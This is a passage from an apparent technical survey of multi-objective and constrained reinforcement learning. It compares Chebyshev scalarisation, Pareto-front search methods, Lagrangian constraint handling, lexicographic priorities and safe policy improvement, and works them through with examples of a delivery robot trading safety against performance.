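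Importance sampling makes rare failures appear more often in simulation. In Cliff World, a designer could simulate slips with a probability of 10% instead of one in a million, and give each simulated slip a weight of 1/100,000 to correct for this. The estimate is then right on average and requires far fewer simulations. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn which events to simulate more often. On a control task, they estimated failure probabilities more accurately than several existing methods. The simulator still has to include the events that cause the failure, because reweighting can't add events that are missing from it.

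## Which methods find the policies that a weighted sum misses?

If the delivery robot's owners judge routes by their expected scores and don't let the robot choose between routes at random, the middle road is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. Other scalarisations can. The best known of these scores each policy by how far it falls short of an ideal. With suitable weights, it can select any Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent may randomise. However, it is harder to optimise than a weighted sum, and much of the recent research addresses that difficulty.

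### Measuring the shortfall

Let Vᵢ* be the highest value that any allowed policy achieves on objective i. These best values together make up the ideal point, which usually no single policy reaches. Chebyshev scalarisation gives each policy its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point,

largest over i of wᵢ(Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(π)),

and selects the policy for which this number is smallest. The robot's ideal point is (10, 10), since the ridge scores 10 on performance and the valley scores 10 on safety. With equal weights of 0.5, the results are:

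| Policy | Scores | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | (10, 0) | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| Middle road | (4, 4) | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| Valley | (0, 10) | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Fair coin toss | (5, 5) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |

The middle road is best unless the robot may randomise, in which case the coin toss is best. The weights needn't be exact, since without coin tosses the middle road is best whenever the weight on performance is between 0.375 and 0.625.

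A weighted sum misses policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto frontier because, on a plot, policies with the same sum lie on a straight line, which can't reach into the dent. A Chebyshev score can find them because policies with the same score lie on an L-shaped line, whose corner can reach into the dent.

There is a simple recipe for weights that select a given Pareto-optimal policy π: make each weight inversely proportional to π's shortfall on that objective. All of π's weighted shortfalls are then equal. Any policy that matches or beats π's score must have a shortfall at least as small on every objective, so it is at least as good as π on all of them. Since nothing dominates π, that policy can only have the same value vector. (A shortfall of zero would break the recipe, so Qiu and colleagues add a tiny constant to every shortfall.)

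In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the treasure worth 16 is 108 units below the best treasure and takes 8 more steps than the shortest trip. The recipe puts a weight of about 0.069 on treasure and 0.931 on time. The submarine then collects the treasure worth 16, which no weighted sum selects.

Chebyshev scalarisation's weights also give finer control when the robot may randomise. If the weight on performance is w, the best policy takes the ridge with probability w and the valley otherwise, so each mix of the two routes is best at its own weights. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the expected scores from (4.9, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9). With a weighted sum, the same change would switch the best policy from always taking the valley to always taking the ridge.

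The units of the objectives still affect which policies are found. If a designer tries weights on treasure in steps of 0.1, the submarine reaches only four of the ten treasures, because treasure varies by 123 units and time by only 18. If the designer first rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1, it reaches seven or eight with the same weights.

### Ties, and a smoother version

Chebyshev scalarisation scores a policy only by its largest weighted shortfall, so a policy can get the same score as one that dominates it. Suppose the middle road is closed but the badly kept path, which scores (7, 0), is open. At equal weights, the ridge, the valley and the path all have a largest weighted shortfall of 5. An optimiser might return the path, even though the ridge is faster and equally safe.

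Qiu and colleagues prove that with positive weights every solution is at least weakly Pareto-optimal, and that a unique solution is fully Pareto-optimal. They also prove that some set of weights yields the whole Pareto front and nothing else. Nobody knows this set in advance, but a designer who tries enough weights and keeps one solution for each will still approach every point on the front, perhaps along with some dominated policies to discard afterwards.

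A designer can also break ties by adding a small multiple of the total weighted shortfall to the score. The ridge then beats the path because its shortfalls total 10 rather than the path's 13.

Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation breaks ties in another way. It replaces the largest weighted shortfall with

τ × log( exp(d₁/τ) + … + exp(dₙ/τ) ),

where dᵢ is the weighted shortfall on objective i and τ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. The largest shortfall dominates this sum when τ is small, but the others still count a little. With τ = 1 and equal weights, the ridge scores 5.007 and the path 5.030, so the ridge wins.

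Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study this version for agents that may randomise. They prove that each choice of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, that this vector is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some weights. The best vector also changes gradually as the weights change, at a bounded rate provided no weight gets too close to zero. This version keeps the original front, whereas an entropy bonus gives similar guarantees only for a modified problem with a different front.

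If the agent may not randomise, τ has to be small. With a large τ, the formula behaves much like a weighted sum and can again miss policies in the dent. At equal weights, the middle road scores 3.69 when τ = 1 and easily beats the ridge and the valley. When τ = 10, it scores 9.93 and loses to the other two, which score 9.74, and no other weights make it win.

### Why the plain worst case is not enough

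A simpler rule is to maximise the lowest objective value. For the robot, this selects the middle road, or the coin toss if the owners allow it. The rule ranks the robot's policies in the same order as Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights, because both objectives have the same ideal value of 10. But it has no weights to adjust, so it can't select the ridge or the valley for owners who prefer them.

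Grand-Clément proves that, in general, every policy that is best in the worst case is weakly Pareto-optimal, and at least one such policy is fully Pareto-optimal. Some of them may be dominated, so to find a fully Pareto-optimal one, a designer can choose the policy with the highest total among those that tie for the best minimum. But the worst-case rule may never select some Pareto-optimal policies, as in the earlier example of a door with two buttons.

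A policy's lowest objective value equals its lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, because the worst choice of weights puts all the weight on that objective. So the rule amounts to choosing a policy and then letting an opponent choose the weights. This is reasonable if the owners don't know the weights, but unsuitable if they have priorities or want to see the whole front before deciding.

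### Rewards that no longer add up

A weighted sum allows rewards to be combined at each step, but the largest shortfall doesn't, because which objective falls furthest short depends on the total rewards. The usual remedy is to give the agent its accumulated rewards as an input. This is right when people judge each run separately, but it can mislead the agent when they judge its average results over many runs.

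Suppose an agent starts with (6, 0) or (0, 6), with equal probability, and then adds (3, 3), (5, 0) or (0, 5). Its goal is to make the lower of its two average totals as high as possible. If it adds 5 to whichever total is lower in the current run, it ends with (6, 5) or (5, 6), for an average of (5.5, 5.5). If it always adds (3, 3), it ends with (9, 3) or (3, 9), for a better average of (6, 6). To recognise that (3, 3) is the better choice, the agent would need the average of what it has collected across all runs, not just the current run's total. Röpke and colleagues point out this mismatch in their own method based on Q-learning, which uses the current run's total because the average is usually impractical to compute.

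Methods that adjust the policy directly can avoid the mismatch. They estimate the policy's average totals, calculate how much a small gain on each objective would improve the scalarised score, and use these numbers as temporary weights. Each small update is then an ordinary problem in which rewards add up. The plain Chebyshev score puts all the temporary weight on whichever objective is currently worst, so the weights can flip back and forth. The smooth version spreads the weight across the objectives. With equal weights and τ = 1, about 99.3% of the temporary weight goes to safety when the robot takes the ridge, and the temporary weights approach equality as its average scores approach (5, 5).

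Qiu and colleagues handle the plain version by turning it into a kind of game. Their algorithm repeats three updates:

1. It improves a separate policy for each objective, to estimate the ideal point.
2. It gradually shifts temporary weights towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall.
3. It improves the main policy on the weighted sum at those temporary weights.

On the robot's problem, the main policy would switch between the ridge and the valley as the weights shifted, and the mixture of policies from all the rounds would approach the coin toss. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. A second version explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any number of weights without exploring again. Both versions mix policies, so they work only if the agent may randomise.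 The paper leaves efficient learning of deterministic policies as an open question.

The guarantees weaken when a neural network represents the policy. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines weighted Chebyshev scalarisation with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates how well the current policy does on each objective, and the actor, guided by the Chebyshev weights, looks for a change to the policy that helps all of them. In theory, this method reaches a Pareto-stationary policy, meaning that no small change to the policy's parameters would improve every objective at once. Every Pareto-optimal policy meets this condition, but so can a dominated one, if the better policy is very different and every small step towards it makes some objective worse. Hairi and colleagues settle for this condition because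 finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in such problems. In simulations with recorded data from a short-video platform, their method did significantly better than the alternatives they tried, but this doesn't show how close the policies were to the front.

### Closing off the search space box by box

Instead of trying many weights and hoping that they cover the front, a designer can keep track of where undiscovered policies could still be. Röpke and colleagues do this with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). It relies on a subroutine, which they call a Pareto oracle, that takes a point and looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that is better than that point on every objective. The search works as follows:

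1. Maximise and minimise each objective separately. This gives the first policies and a box that contains the whole front.
2. Choose a point at the lower corner of a region that could still contain an undiscovered policy, preferably a large region.
3. Run the oracle on that point.
4. If the oracle finds a policy, add it to the front. Discard everything the policy dominates, and everything better than it on all objectives, since no such policy can exist. Smaller regions remain.
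5. If the oracle finds nothing, close the region above the point.
6. Stop when no remaining region could contain a policy further than a chosen tolerance from one already found.

For the robot without coin tosses, step 1 finds the ridge and the valley, and the box runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10). The oracle then looks for a policy above 0 on both objectives and finds the middle road. Two regions remain, one with performance above 4 and safety between 0 and 4, and the other with safety above 4 and performance between 0 and 4. The oracle finds nothing in either, so after three calls the search has found the whole front and shown that it is complete.

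The search can also stop early and still guarantee a limit on how far an undiscovered policy could be from the nearest known one. Before the first call, the two could differ by up to 10 points on some objective. This limit falls to 4 points after the first call and to zero after the third.

If the range of each objective divided by the tolerance is k, the search needs at most

kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ

iterations for n objectives. With k = 10, that is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. IPRO is therefore practical for a trade-off between safety and performance, but the guarantee becomes expensive if safety itself splits into several objectives.

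The oracle is the difficult part. It can maximise a Chebyshev-style score measured from the chosen point instead of the ideal point, or it can treat the chosen point as a set of minimum requirements and maximise the total reward. If the agent may randomise and the decision process is small and known, such an oracle runs in polynomial time. For deterministic policies with memory, the problem is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues used neural networks, which can miss a policy that exists. If a later discovery contradicts an earlier failure, IPRO replays the search with the correction. But if nothing later reveals the missed policy, it stays missing and the guarantee no longer holds.

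The oracle was built from three learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. The table shows the distance from the policies found to the farthest one missed, averaged over five runs. On the two harder tasks, the true front had to be estimated by pooling the results of all the methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
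|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto conditioned networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| Weighted sum, GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Weighted sum, Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

IPRO finds the treasures that weighted sums miss. Pareto conditioned networks do too, but they are designed for deterministic tasks. On Minecart, whose Pareto front has no concave regions, weighted sums do slightly better. The DQN version does badly on both larger tasks, Minecart and MO-Reacher. The mismatch between the current run and the average may contribute on Minecart, where outcomes are random, but MO-Reacher is deterministic, so the poor result there must have another cause.

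IPRO also needs more training data than its competitors, because it learns one policy at a time. On Minecart, its results kept improving up to ten million steps.

### Moving between neighbouring corners

If the agent may randomise and the decision process is fully known, the front can be computed exactly. The method of Li and colleagues uses the fact that neighbouring corners of the front almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state:

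1. Find the best policy for any one set of positive weights. This is a corner of the front. Put it in a queue.
2. Take a policy from the queue and evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state. Discard those that others in this group dominate.
3. Compute the flat faces that meet at the current policy, using only the policy and its remaining neighbours.
4. Keep each face that lies on the Pareto front, and add its new corners to the queue. A face qualifies if some positive weights make all its points equally good and nothing else better. If a face fails, check its edges too, because an edge can be on the front when the face is not.
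5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

In the earlier two-state example, the deterministic policies have values (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). Suppose step 1 finds (6.5, 8). Its two neighbours are (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2), and the lines to both are on the front. The only other neighbour of each is (10, 2.5), which lies behind the front. The queue is then empty, and the search has found three corners and the two edges between them.

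The search evaluated the policy with value (10, 2.5) and rejected it, although no deterministic policy dominates it. So this method finds the compromises between corners that weighted sums miss, but it doesn't find unsupported deterministic policies. Owners who rule out randomising need something like IPRO instead.

The advantage is speed. A process with 8 states and 7 actions has more than 5.7 million deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours. The search also solves a full planning problem only once, while optimistic linear support, the weight-choosing method behind OLSAR, solves one for every new set of weights. Li and colleagues tested their method on tiny processes, with 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions. With three objectives, it found every face of the front, and its running time stayed manageable while the time needed to compare all deterministic policies rose steeply.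 With four objectives, it also scaled better than optimistic linear support. However, the method needs exact transition probabilities and rewards. If a designer has to estimate them, errors could lead the search to policies that are not on the true front.

### One network for every weight

Many recent methods train a single policy network that takes the weights as an input, so users can change their priorities without retraining. Kubo and colleagues built a policy of this kind with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation. Each update uses the temporary weights described above and penalises large changes from the previous policy. In exact calculations on small problems, the gap to the best score shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates.

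On a four-state problem with 100 sets of weights, the weighted sum returned only corners of the front, and CAPQL, which adds an entropy bonus, covered the front unevenly. The new method covered it more densely and evenly. In a comparison of six methods on eight larger tasks with neural networks, the new method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, compared with 4.12 for CAPQL and 4.25 for a plain weighted sum. Its lead in rank on average utility was much smaller (3.12 against 3.38 for the runner-up) and well within the margin of error. The theory doesn't cover neural networks, so these rankings are the only evidence that the approach works at this scale.

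Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation works less well on harder fronts. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a policy with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy acts as a city planner that assigns resources to competing needs, one unit at a time. In one problem, an objective earns nothing until the planner has produced more than five units for it. The planner often stopped short of that threshold and wasted the resources. Many of its answers scored zero on the second of the two objectives, although at most one such result can be Pareto-optimal. In another problem, whose front is in several pieces, the planner settled on locally good allocations and missed whole parts of the front.

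The coverage theorem is about exact optima, so these failures don't contradict it. Every policy on the front may have weights that make it optimal, but the learning algorithm still has to find that optimum. A network that responds smoothly to the weights is also a poor fit for a front with gaps, where a small change in weight should sometimes cause a jump. The Chebyshev policy was still the most robust of the four methods tested on the hardest problems, so another scalarisation would probably not have helped.

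Training problems can also make a weighted sum miss policies it could in principle find. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO with ordinary weights on simulated robots. PPO learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. If an action does 3 points better than expected on speed and 3 points worse on energy use, the two cancel out at equal weights and PPO learns nothing from that action. In their tests, combining the objectives this early removed 60–65% of the total size of the advantages.

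D³PO applies PPO's limit on updates to each objective separately and applies the weights afterwards. It also penalises the network if its behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. On a two-objective humanoid walking task, D³PO achieved a hypervolume of 403,000, compared with 208,000 for the best competitor. Without either of the two changes, the policies collapsed to a single point on this task.

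The results are more convincing than the lost-information explanation. If the owners value both objectives equally, an action that gains 3 and loses 3 is neutral, and the cancellation is correct. The benefit may come from rescaling and limiting each objective separately, which makes training more stable. The penalty for similar behaviour can also do harm. The robot should take the ridge whether the weight on performance is 0.6 or 0.9, but the penalty pushes it to behave differently at the two weights. Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't find policies in a dent.

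### What hypervolume leaves out

Most of these comparisons use hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, down to a reference point. It rewards policies that are good and well spread out, and it never falls when a set gains a policy. But the result depends heavily on the reference point, which the researcher chooses. For the robot's three routes, the effect of leaving out the middle road is:

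| Reference point | All three routes | Ridge and valley only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| (−10, −10) | 316 | 300 | 95% |
| (−100, −100) | 12,016 | 12,000 | 99.9% |

The middle road always adds the same square, 4 points wide and 4 high. Lowering the reference point enlarges the area that the other two routes already dominate, so the square becomes a smaller share of the total and missing the middle road seems less important. This is also why finding only the two extremes of Deep Sea Treasure scores 97%. The distance measure in the IPRO tests doesn't depend on the reference point. It is 6 points without the middle road, but calculating it requires a good estimate of the true front.

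Hypervolume is also a weak measure of how reliable a network is when a user asks for one policy. A network that gives ten poor answers for every good one can still score well, because dominated policies don't reduce the total. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measure the share of a network's answers that aren't dominated by any of its other answers. On three problems with five objectives, Pareto set learning, the method with the highest hypervolume on most of their problems, had shares of only 16%, 9% and 22%.

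Their other measure tests whether an objective improves when its weight increases. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 0.5 should mean no relationship. In one problem with 100 resources and 100 needs, replacing a simple network with one designed for graphs raised hypervolume from 7.9 to 33.7 million but lowered this score from 0.82 to 0.54. The second network found much better policies overall, but a user could hardly rely on getting a safer policy by raising the weight on safety.

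## Should safety be an objective, a constraint or an overriding priority?

When safety is one objective in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in performance can always make up for a loss of safety. Designers who object to this can set a minimum level of safety instead, or rank safety above performance. With suitable numbers, all of these approaches can lead the delivery robot to the same policy, but they may lead it to different policies when the available routes change.

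### A minimum level of safety

A constrained Markov decision process has several rewards, but the agent maximises only one of them. The others restrict which policies it may use. With one limit on safety, the problem is to

maximise V₁(π) subject to V₂(π) ≥ c,

where V₁ is expected performance, V₂ is expected safety and c is the threshold. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defends such models on the ground that several objectives are usually the easiest way to specify what people want.

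Suppose the robot's owners require an expected safety score of at least 4. The ridge, at (10, 0), fails. The middle road, at (4, 4), and the valley, at (0, 10), both pass, so the middle road is the best deterministic choice. A robot that may randomise between the ridge and the valley can do better. If it takes the ridge with probability p, its expected safety is 10(1 − p), which is at least 4 when p is at most 0.6. The best policy takes the ridge as often as this limit permits, on 60% of trips, and the valley on the other 40%, for expected scores of (6, 4).

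This is a linear programme, because both values are linear in the occupancy measure (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023, *ReLOAD*). If the process is small and known, a standard solver finds the exact answer.

Changing the threshold traces out the front. If the robot may randomise, the answer for threshold c is (10 − c, c), so every point on the front has its own threshold. If it may not, the answer is the ridge at c = 0, the middle road for thresholds above 0 and up to 4, and the valley for higher thresholds. Varying the threshold therefore finds the middle road, which no weighted sum selects. In general, every Pareto-optimal policy solves the constrained problem with its own safety score as the threshold, since a policy that met the threshold and performed better would dominate it. The designer only has to break ties for the best performance in favour of the safest policy, since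 less safe ones are dominated.

### The price of the limit

For larger problems, designers usually turn the limit into a price. They choose a multiplier λ, which can't be negative, and maximise

V₁(π) + λ(V₂(π) − 4).

The three routes then score:

- ridge: 10 − 4λ
- middle road: 4
- valley: 6λ

The ridge scores highest when λ is below 1, and the valley scores highest when it is above 1. At λ = 1 they tie at 6, which is also the performance of the best randomised policy within the limit. The right multiplier makes the highest score as low as possible, and if the agent may randomise, that minimum equals the best performance within the limit. Without randomisation the two numbers can differ, as they do here, where the best deterministic performance within the limit is 4. The middle road does not score highest at any λ.

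The multiplier also measures how much performance is lost for each extra unit of safety required. In the earlier two-state example, the corners of the front were (12.5, 2), (6.5, 8) and (4, 8.5). If the second objective is safety, the multiplier is 1 as the requirement rises from 2 to 8, and 5 as it rises from 8 to 8.5. Owners who see that jump may decide that the last half point of safety isn't worth the lost performance.

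Using the right multiplier as a fixed weight in an ordinary problem with one reward may not solve the constrained problem. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the assumption that it will. Because of the tie at λ = 1, the optimiser may return the ridge, which breaks the limit, or the valley, which is 6 points safer than the limit requires but delivers no performance.

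*Position* (2025), which urges deep-learning researchers to replace fixed penalties with constraints, gives an example with infinitely many options and the same outcome. Each option is an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees. With scores converted so that higher is better, its performance is 1 − cos x and its safety is 1 − sin x. The whole front curves inward, so any fixed penalty leads to either full performance with no safety or full safety with no performance, although the best option within the limit lies in between. The paper also argues that penalties take a lot of effort to tune and turn hard requirements into soft trade-offs.

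### Why training swings between extremes

Since nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, algorithms usually learn it along with the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. In the version in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the multiplier falls when the agent exceeds its target and rises when the agent misses it. For the robot, such a rule could be

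new λ = λ + 0.05 × (4 − V₂).

If the robot always takes the best route at the current multiplier, training might go like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Safety | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Ridge | 0 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.15 | Valley | 10 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Ridge | 0 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | Valley | 10 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Ridge | 0 | +0.20 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.95 and the cycle repeats. The robot has taken the ridge three times and the valley twice, so its average scores are (6, 4), as they should be. But if training stops after round 5, the owners get a robot that always takes the ridge.

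The average meets the safety target because each round changes the multiplier by 0.05 times that round's safety shortfall, so the total shortfall is the total change in the multiplier divided by 0.05. As long as the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the total shortfall does too, and the average shortfall shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate, though the shortfall in the last round need not shrink.

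Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run, the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The usual practice of averaging learning curves over several runs hid this problem by making training look stable.

A designer can deploy the average policy by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each run. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that this takes a lot of memory and that the safety limit holds only on average over the draw, while any single stored policy may exceed it by a wide margin. Averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't work either.

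Other remedies are meant to stop the swings. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used a standard engineering controller to adjust the multiplier according to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, as well as past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, though it has been tested only in simulation. ReLOAD updates both the policy and the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, so that each anticipates how the other will change. Both need this correction, because they can still cycle if only one has it. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), an uncorrected method ended with a policy that broke the constraint, while the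 engineering controller and a method with anticipating updates barely oscillated.

Lu, Lin and colleagues instead add a small entropy bonus, which smooths the switch between routes as it does in CAPQL. In the robot example, with a bonus of size 1 and the same multiplier rule, the multiplier settles at about 0.96 within a few rounds. The robot then takes the ridge on 56% of trips, the valley on 37% and the middle road on the rest, for expected scores of (5.87, 4). The bonus removes the swings but lowers performance by 0.13 points. Lu, Lin and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches the best one, and unlike most earlier proofs, theirs does not assume that the agent may start in any state. The simplest version may need many updates, because halving the error can take about 11 times as many.

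The right answer remains just as random, and the final policy still sends the robot along the ridge on more than half of its trips.

### The safe Pareto front

The owners may have several performance objectives as well as a safety limit. Suppose they want speed and long battery life, and require a safety score of at least 4:

| Route | Speed | Battery life | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 10 | 8 | 0 |
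| Middle road | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Valley | 4 | 7 | 10 |

A policy is safe Pareto-optimal if it meets the limit and no other policy that meets the limit dominates it on the remaining objectives. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) defined a front of such policies in *Safe and Balanced*. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, the safe front here contains only the middle road and the valley.

Unsafe policies should be removed before the front is computed, because otherwise they can exclude safe ones. The ridge dominates both other routes on speed and battery life, so the ordinary front for those two objectives contains only the ridge. Deleting the ridge afterwards because it is unsafe would leave no policies.

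If the designer includes safety as a third objective when computing the front, deletion keeps both routes, because any policy that dominates a safe one must be at least as safe. But it can also keep too many routes. A fourth route with speed 6, battery life 2 and safety 9 would stay on the front because it is safer than the middle road, even though the middle road is safe enough and better on both other objectives.

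Randomising between routes replaces the whole safe front with a single policy, which takes the ridge on 60% of trips and the valley on 40%. This policy scores 7.6 on both speed and battery life, just meets the limit and dominates every other safe policy. The robot still takes the ridge on most trips, although that route fails the limit by itself.

### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may break a safety limit long before it finds a good policy. Gu and colleagues' algorithm corrects such violations as they occur. It improves the objectives when the current policy meets every limit. Otherwise, it corrects one of the violations until the policy complies.

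In October 2026 Li, Shu and colleagues published *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which aims to prevent violations from the start. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or safety costs, but it knows one policy that meets every limit with room to spare, and how safe that policy is. For a self-driving car, that policy could be a slow, rule-based controller. There are finitely many states and actions, and each episode has a fixed number of steps.

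In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates a candidate policy with optimistic estimates of the rewards, so that the agent has a reason to try things it knows little about.
2. It calculates the lowest safety score that the candidate could have, given the data so far.
3. It tosses a biased coin between the known safe policy and the candidate, and follows the winner for the whole episode. The coin favours the safe policy just enough that the expected safety score meets the limit even if the candidate is as bad as step 2 allows.

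If the valley is known to score 10 and the robot has no data about anything else, the candidate might score 0. To keep its expected score at 4 or above, the robot must take the valley with at least 40% probability. As the data improve, the worst case improves and the robot needs to take the valley less often.

Li, Shu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes and the final policy meet the limits. The final policy's distance from the best safe policy, measured with smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T episodes, the same rate as for Qiu and colleagues' method without safety limits. Halving the known policy's margin above the limit roughly quadruples the main term of the bound on this distance. The method computes the final policy by averaging the occupancy measures, so it doesn't need to store the earlier policies. Like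 Qiu and colleagues' method, it has a version that explores only once for all weights.

"No violation" here means only that the average over the coin toss's two outcomes meets the limit, because the proof treats the toss and both outcomes as one policy. In the first episode, the coin may well select the candidate, which chooses its actions uniformly at random. This is acceptable if the limit concerns, say, total wear on a fleet of robots, but not if it concerns harm to pedestrians.

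It also matters a great deal whether the agent knows a safe policy in advance. If it knows one but not how safe it is, it can run that policy until its estimate is good enough, without breaking any limit. If it knows none, it has to search for one and may break the limits while searching. The total violation then stays below a bound that doesn't keep growing with the number of episodes but can be enormous. For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a margin of 1, the formula gives a search of around 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The actual search may be much shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

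### Ranking safety first

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives by priority. The agent finds the policies that are best on the first objective and uses the second only to choose among those that tie. If safety comes first, the robot takes the valley, because no other policy scores 10 on safety.

Exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives usually have no influence. Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* therefore allows slack, an amount by which the agent may fall short of the best value on the first objective to improve the second. With a slack of 6, the robot may use any policy with a safety score of at least 4, and the answer is again (6, 4), or the middle road if the robot may not randomise.

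Wray and Zilberstein's example is a car that can drive itself only on major roads. The driver may be tired, and a sensor detects this correctly 75% of the time. Travel time is the first priority, and the second objective penalises the car for leaving a tired driver in control or not driving itself where it could. The car may therefore take a slightly longer route to reach roads where it can take over. They solved the problem approximately for maps of ten American cities, the largest with 2,228 states.

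Safety therefore ranks second in this example, but slack makes the ranking matter less. If the delivery robot puts performance first with a slack of 4, it must score at least 6 on performance, and the safest way to do that is the same 60:40 mixture. The size of the slack determines the compromise, at least when the robot may randomise.

The method limits the loss at each decision to (1 − γ)δ so that the total loss stays within a slack of δ. If γ = 0.9 and δ is 10 seconds, each decision may lose at most 1 second. This limit is cautious because it leaves room for a loss at every step. It would forbid a single detour that adds 5 seconds, even if the total loss stayed within 10 seconds.

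Lesser and Abate, in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority*, found a flaw in the approximate version of this method. When it compares actions, it can assume one future plan for the first objective and a different one for the second, although the agent can follow only one. The claimed bound on the loss therefore doesn't hold without a correction. Their own algorithm uses the same plan for both objectives.

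They applied it to a boiler that slowly clogs up. The controller receives only a noisy measure of the clogging, which runs from 0 to 100, and the boiler breaks down at 80. Cleaning costs €100. The first objective is the probability of getting through 30 days without a breakdown, and the second is the total cost of fuel and cleaning.

With no slack, the controller cleaned the boiler at least every other day and spent over €1,000, even though it chose the cheaper action whenever two actions were equally safe. With a slack of 10 percentage points, it cleaned the boiler at most once. The probability of avoiding a breakdown hardly changed, so strict priority had spent nearly all of that money on a negligible gain in safety. (The paper gives the daily allowance as 1/30, although its own formula makes it 1/300. The larger figure would guarantee nothing over 30 days, but the computed loss stayed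 within 10 points anyway.)

### No worse than the current policy

Thresholds and slack require somebody to choose a number. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) takes that number from the performance of the policy already in use. SPIBB stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. The agent learns only from records of the current policy, and the user supplies a weight for each objective. The algorithm maximises the weighted sum among policies that, with high probability, are no worse than the current one on any objective, up to a small error. It also stays close to the current policy where the records contain little data.

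If the robot currently takes the middle road, neither the ridge nor the valley is an acceptable replacement, since each is worse on one objective. Choosing between them at random is acceptable if the probability of taking the ridge is between 40% and 60%.

In tests on 100 random grids with pits, simply maximising the weighted sum often made at least one objective worse, however much data there was. SPIBB kept such failures below the 10% target unless its settings allowed large departures from the current policy.

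Satija and colleagues also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients to learn treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective rewards survival and the other penalises treatments that doctors rarely gave. In the table, higher survival scores and lower rare-treatment scores are better. All scores are estimates from past records.

| Policy | Weights (survival, avoiding rare treatments) | Survival | Rare treatments |
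|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| SPIBB | 1, 0 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Weighted sum | 1, 1 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| SPIBB | 1, 1 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Weighted sum | 0, 1 | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| SPIBB | 0, 1 | 76.1 | 0.07 |

With equal weights, both methods do well. When the weights leave out one objective, the weighted sum makes that objective worse than under the doctors, and SPIBB doesn't. (The survival score of 97.7 is also doubtful, because it relies on treatments with little data behind them.)

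But SPIBB was far from finding the best policy within its own limits. It scored 66.1 on survival when set to maximise survival alone, but 86.8 when set to weigh both objectives equally, and the second policy still did better than the doctors on both objectives. A method that really maximised survival within those limits would have scored at least 86.8. The tuning may have made SPIBB too cautious in the first case.

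Requiring a new policy to be no less safe than the current one still allows a dangerous policy if current practice is dangerous. When current practice is already safe, the rule excludes even an excellent trade, such as giving up a tenth of a point of safety for 6 points of performance.

### What happens when the routes change

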